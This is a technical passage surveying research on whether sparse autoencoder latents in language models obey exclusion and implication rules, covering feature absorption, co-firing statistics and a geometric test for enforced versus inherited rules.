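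The gate also passes on the parent's mistakes. If the parent fails to fire on a sentence about Monday, Monday's latent cannot fire either, however high its score. A tree allows each latent only one parent, which may not suit a language model's concepts. In the Gemma-2-2B autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied, tokens for a two-letter prefix often fell within the firing regions of both letters' latents. They suggest replacing the tree with a lattice or graph, where a latent can have several parents.

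## Do trained sparse autoencoders obey exclusion and implication rules?

In trained autoencoders, latents that match nested human concepts are rarely nested themselves. Latents do nest and exclude one another on real data, but often not as one would expect from their labels. The evidence so far suggests that most of these relations come from the data rather than the encoder.

### Nested labels without nested latents

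Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using Gemma-2-2B. They took the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters and placed each one after two worked examples that name a word's first letter. They recorded the token's activation after layer 12 and passed it to 36 autoencoders from SAEBench, a benchmark suite. Half were ReLU and half TopK. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which between 18 and 694 were active on an average token. A linear classifier could read the first letter from the activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained first-letter information that a hyperplane could use.

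Each label's match was the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the label's tokens. One latent counted as nested inside another if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it also activated the other. Even in the 0.8% of pairs that counted as nested, some tokens may therefore activate the inner latent but not the outer one. The table gives percentages of pairs and omits the few in which the order was reversed.

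| Smaller label and larger label | Pairs | Nested | Merged | Not nested | No suitable latent for larger label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-letter opening, first letter | 11,484 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| random subset, first letter (control) | 11,484 | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| three-letter opening, two-letter opening | 39,636 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| word list, its group (weekdays, time) | 396 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
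| random subset, the group (control) | 396 | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| all pairs, without controls | 58,104 | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

No implication can fail in a merged pair, but the autoencoder no longer distinguishes the two labels. In the controls, where a random set of "s" words replaces the "st" words, the pair almost never fails to nest, so the failures to nest are not an artefact of comparing small sets with large ones.

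The failures occur because a latent that matches a letter usually responds to that letter anywhere near the start of a word. For example, the latent for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". A word that begins with "tw" can therefore activate the latents for both "t" and "w". In one TopK autoencoder, the latent for "w" becomes the match for "tw" because it fires on fewer tokens than the one for "t", and it overlaps little with the latent for "t". Across the autoencoders, the first letter's latent covered a two-letter opening in 96% of cases, and the second letter's latent in 44%.

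The implication from a label to its parent's latent therefore usually holds. For example, if a word begins with "tw", the latent for "t" probably fires. But the implication from one latent to another fails. Exclusions fail for the same reason, so the latents for "t" and "w" can fire on the same word even though no word has both as its first letter.

### More active latents, fewer broken implications

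The number of active latents strongly affects whether a parent latent fires with its child. Zhang and colleagues chose a parent for each letter by comparing encoder rows with the linear classifier's direction for that letter. They counted any other latent as a child if at least half of the tokens it fired on began with the letter. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for three TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents.

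| Active latents per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when a child fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Share of the parent's tokens that begin with the letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which the parent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At 640 active latents, the implication almost always holds, but the parent is nearly useless as a detector of its letter. It fires on most of the words beginning with each of about nine letters, so it would often fire with a child by chance. The middle column is more encouraging because the parent fires with its child 91% of the time and still covers only one letter on average, though more than half of the tokens it fires on begin with something else.

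### Feature absorption as a failed implication

Zhang and colleagues measured feature absorption, in which a parent latent fails to fire when a more specific one does, using a criterion from David Chanin and colleagues. A token counts as absorbed if a linear classifier correctly identifies its first letter, no parent latent for that letter fires, and some other latent contributes at least 40% of the activation's component in the classifier's direction. In the widest TopK autoencoders, with 20 to 40 active latents, 22–32% of correctly classified tokens were absorbed. With 160 or more active latents, no TopK autoencoder exceeded 2.4%. The rate in ReLU autoencoders was at most 7.8%, but the sparsest of these had no latent for the letter.

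In one TopK autoencoder with k = 40, the latent for "s" did not fire on 682 test tokens that begin with "s". Other latents absorbed 486 of these tokens, and a single latent absorbed 306 of the 486. That latent fires on "stal" and "stasis", but also on "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with "s". It seems to detect the letters "st" anywhere in a word.

Absorption is therefore a different kind of failure from the one usually described, in which a child latent inside its parent takes over some of the parent's inputs. "Contains st" does not imply "has s near the start", so an encoder that represented both concepts perfectly would still let the first latent fire without the second. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 autoencoders, and 99.99% of them were incomparable with their parent, meaning that neither latent lay inside the other.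 The selection rule makes this result somewhat more likely, because an absorbing latent must fire on at least three tokens where the parent is silent, but it does not force the result, since such a latent could still share 70% of its tokens with the parent.

The broken rule is therefore that a token with the label should activate the latent. "Stasis" begins with "s", but the latent for "s" is off. In TopK autoencoders, this is mostly rank interference, where other latents outrank the parent. At k = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child fired. In ReLU autoencoders, the parent's score was too low.

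### Nesting that the labels do not contain

Trained latents can also nest where no hierarchy exists. Zhang and colleagues' planar experiment used twelve overlapping clusters, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each cluster, they took the latents that fired on every training point and found the region where those latents fired together. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters farther out, while those for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours.

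Halfspaces are a likely explanation. A latent whose row points outward can exclude everything on the near side of an inner cluster, but its firing region extends outward without limit, so it also includes whatever lies behind that cluster. TopK autoencoders showed the same one-sidedness. Reading these regions as concepts would suggest parent-child relationships that the data do not have. When a cluster's region contained another whole cluster, the best group of latents for the first cluster matched some other cluster better in 83% of cases for ReLU autoencoders and 80% for TopK.

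Some of the nesting in Gemma-2-2B's autoencoders reflects relations between concepts. Zhang and colleagues compared 269,580 latents with one another, without using labels, and found the smallest latent that contained each one. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay inside a latent for news media. When the containing latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the sampled pairs passed a test of whether the smaller latent's concept was a kind of the larger one's. But 87% of the nested latents lay inside one that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of such pairs passed.

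The encoder rows of a nested latent and the latent containing it were nearly perpendicular. With independent thresholds, a pairwise implication holds on all of R^d only if the rows are parallel, so these rules are inherited. Limiting the length of the inputs would hardly change this. With perpendicular rows, the cap condition requires the containing latent's threshold, measured from the centre of the ball, to be negative, so that latent would have to fire at the centre.

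### Implications that come and go with the text

Another way to recognise an inherited rule is to keep the encoder and change the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* contains such an experiment, although it was designed to test a theory of which latents an optimal autoencoder can have. The theory compares the angle between two latents' decoder directions with the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. A child that never fires without its parent has no range while the parent is off, so hierarchies are unstable in this theory unless the two directions coincide. Exclusions are much safer, because two mutually exclusive latents satisfy the theory's condition at any angle if each is off on at least half of the inputs.

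The experiment used a ReLU autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. About 3,700 latents fired often enough to test, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs failed the condition on OpenWebText, so no latent in that group fired only when another latent with a different direction did. This doesn't contradict the nesting that Zhang and colleagues found, because they allowed up to 30% exceptions.

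The same autoencoder did produce violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words such as "as" and "like" did. On code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary web text responded to nested indentation, and whenever it did, a latent for stray spaces and indentation also fired. These implications appeared without any change to the weights, and they fail on OpenWebText, so they are inherited rules. This conclusion relies only on the record of which latents fired, not on the theory of optimal autoencoders.

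### Reading several latents together

When a group of latents identifies a concept, the rule is that if every latent in the group fires, the input belongs to the concept. Zhang and colleagues looked for such groups in their autoencoders for photographs and Yelp reviews. The inputs were embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes for a whole image or piece of text. The embeddings had 768 dimensions for the photographs, which came from the Imagenette dataset, and 1,536 for the review sentences.

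For photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, one ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.446, while five together reached 0.768. For one-star sentences, using three latents raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. For thirteen of the fifteen classes, the best ReLU score came from a group of latents. Each added latent excludes some inputs outside the class, but it can also exclude inputs that belong to it. In very sparse autoencoders, where different latents cover different parts of a class, adding latents usually lowered the score. The best group size rose with the number of active latents, with average rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82.

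A linear classifier trained with the Imagenette labels had an average F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, so hyperplanes could separate the classes almost perfectly. The best groups of latents reached 0.752 in ReLU autoencoders and 0.897 in TopK ones. The comparison is uneven because the autoencoders never saw the labels, but it shows that the separation theorems do not explain their lower scores.

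Groups of latents could also identify a class that was missing from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained without tench, the best group of TopK latents had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when tench was included. The F1 of the best ReLU group fell from 0.87 to 0.74. About 94% of the images it picked out were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images.

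### What co-firing statistics can show

To find exclusions, researchers usually begin by counting how often latents fire together. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a coefficient φ that corrects for how often each latent fires, and treats lower values as evidence that latents represent more elementary concepts. If the two latents fire with frequencies p_1 and p_2, and together with frequency p_12, the standard coefficient of that name is

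φ = (p_12 − p_1·p_2) / √(p_1(1 − p_1)·p_2(1 − p_2)).

The φ coefficient is poor at detecting rules between rare latents. If two latents each fire on one token in a thousand and never together, φ is about −0.001, which is hard to tell from zero. If one latent fires on one token in a thousand, and another fires on all of those tokens and on one in a hundred overall, the first implies the second perfectly, but φ is only 0.31. Conditional frequencies, such as how often a parent latent fires when its child does, describe implications better. Detecting exclusions also takes a lot of data, because two independent latents that each fire on one token in a thousand have about a 37% chance of never firing together in a million tokens.

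Pairwise counts can also mislead when a third latent causes two others to fire together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, address this with the Ising model, which assigns each activation pattern a probability using one number for each latent and another, called a coupling, for each pair. A negative coupling means that two latents fire together less than the rest of the model would predict. In a synthetic test with 512 latents and 128-dimensional inputs built from known curves and surfaces, the couplings grouped the latents by the shape they represented.

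Their work also suggests why exclusions might be common. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for continuous concepts such as dates, ages and colours lie along curved shapes. When each latent responds to a different part of such a shape, latents for distant parts rarely fire together. Two of those latents might well fire together if the activations left the shape.

No statistic of this kind can distinguish rules the encoder enforces from rules it inherits from the data, because it depends only on the patterns that occur in the data. In the earlier example with seven weekday latents on a circle, every such statistic is the same whether the clusters lie at distance 1.2 or 1.5 from the origin, but the average of a Monday and a Tuesday activation switches on both latents only at 1.5. Hindupur and colleagues correlate the sets of inputs on which latents fire in autoencoders trained on a formal language,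 and these correlations have the same limitation.

### Opposed encoder rows

The encoder's weights also provide evidence, because near-opposite rows can prevent two latents from firing together on any input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds its pairs of dense latents in both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. The pairs do not appear to be accidents of training, because a new autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations with the dense latents' directions removed learned almost no dense latents.

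The two latents in a pair often alternate within a text. In one text, one latent fired on passages with facts about a casino, and the other fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In a different text, one of the same two latents fired on passages about healthcare and the other on passages about a press conference. This alternation suggests an exclusion, but these examples don't measure how often both latents fire together.

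*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains the pairs with a model in which the data vary along a single line. If a quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, one latent is enough in the limit of a weak sparsity penalty. Otherwise the best solution has two latents with opposite decoder directions, one for each side of the median. In that case, the latents exclude each other because they split one quantity between them, and they need not stand for different concepts.

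Opposed pairs of concepts may be rare. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a design in which a single latent can be positive or negative, and inspects the 64 strongest latents in each of six autoencoders. In the middle of Pythia-1B, 5 of the 64 latents took both signs substantially. In the middle of SmolLM3-3B, and at the outputs of both models' feed-forward layers, at most one did. These were selected latents from a single training run, so the counts are only a rough indication. An ordinary autoencoder may also represent two opposed features with a single latent, as in the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, and in that case there is no exclusion between latents to measure.

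### A test that separates enforced from inherited rules

For two latents that never fire together in the data, we can look for an input that would activate both and ask how far it lies from real activations. Scale both encoder rows to length 1, adjusting the thresholds to match, and let ρ be the cosine between them. Measure lengths and thresholds from a centre c, such as the mean activation, which means subtracting w_i·c from each threshold. If both thresholds are positive and ρ is zero or negative, the nearest point where both scores reach their thresholds lies at distance

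D = √((t_1² − 2ρ·t_1·t_2 + t_2²) / (1 − ρ²)).

The formula also works for positive ρ, unless the smaller threshold is at most ρ times the larger one, in which case D equals the larger threshold. If D is at least R, the distance from the centre to the farthest real activation, the encoder enforces the exclusion on the whole ball of radius R. The condition D ≥ R is an easily computed form of the cap condition.

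Suppose the thresholds are 20 and 30, the median activation lies 60 from the centre, and the farthest lies 100 away.

| Cosine between rows | D | Can both latents fire within the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | yes, well below the median length |
| −0.6 | 56.2 | yes, just below the median length |
| −0.9 | 111.9 | no |

At a cosine of −0.9, every input of realistic length obeys the rule. At −0.6, some inputs of realistic length break it, but the nearest point that activates both latents may lie in a direction that real activations never take. The second step is therefore to test mixtures of real activations.

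This step needs only two numbers for each activation, its scores on the two latents. If any weighted average of real activations makes both latents fire, then some weighted average of just two activations does too. We can show this by plotting each activation by its two scores and drawing the convex hull of the points. If we start at a point in the hull where both latents fire and raise both scores equally, we reach an edge of the hull with both latents still firing. That edge joins two real activations, one of which must activate only latent 1 and the other only latent 2. Checking all such pairs therefore covers every possible weighted average.

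The next table continues the example with a cosine of −0.6 and three activations, A, B and C. All three sets of scores are possible within the ball of radius 100.

| Input | Score 1 (threshold 20) | Score 2 (threshold 30) | Latents on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −10 | 1 |
| B | −5 | 55 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| 42% A and 58% B | 18.1 | 27.7 | none |
| 40% C and 60% B | 25 | 33 | 1, 2 |

No mixture of A and B activates both latents, because latent 1 switches off before latent 2 switches on. If all the data resembled A and B, the encoder would enforce the exclusion on every mixture of the data, though not on the whole ball. But the data also include activation C, and both latents fire between 55% and 67% of the way from C to B, so the exclusion is inherited.

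The same test works for an implication if we reverse the signs of the parent's row and threshold, which turns "the parent is off" into "the reversed latent is on". We then mix an activation on which both latents fire with one on which neither does. If the rows are perpendicular and both thresholds are positive, the first step fails, because the nearest input that activates the child gives the parent a score of zero. Many of the nested latents in Gemma-2-2B's autoencoders would probably fail this way. For a TopK encoder, the two scores are not enough, so we have to run each mixture through the whole encoder.

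A mixture of two activations can be a meaningful input even if it never arises from ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues moved a language model's activations gradually from the average for one day, such as Wednesday, to the average for the next, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. People who steer a model by editing its activations also produce inputs of this kind, so they have reason to know which rules would still hold for these inputs.

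No published study appears to have run this test on a trained encoder, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues came close when they evaluated groups of latents on artificial embeddings. These points matched the real data in length and in angle to the mean direction, but their remaining direction was random. When they made up 20% of the evaluation, 2.2% of them fell inside the groups' regions for Imagenette and 0.6% for Yelp. At 80%, the groups that best excluded the artificial points made more mistakes on real photographs, with the error rising from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU autoencoders.

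That experiment tests whether a group of latents stays inactive away from the data, not whether two latents exclude each other. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random directions may be easier to exclude than points close to existing concepts. For these embeddings, they kept only points outside the convex hull of the data, whereas every mixture of real activations lies inside it.
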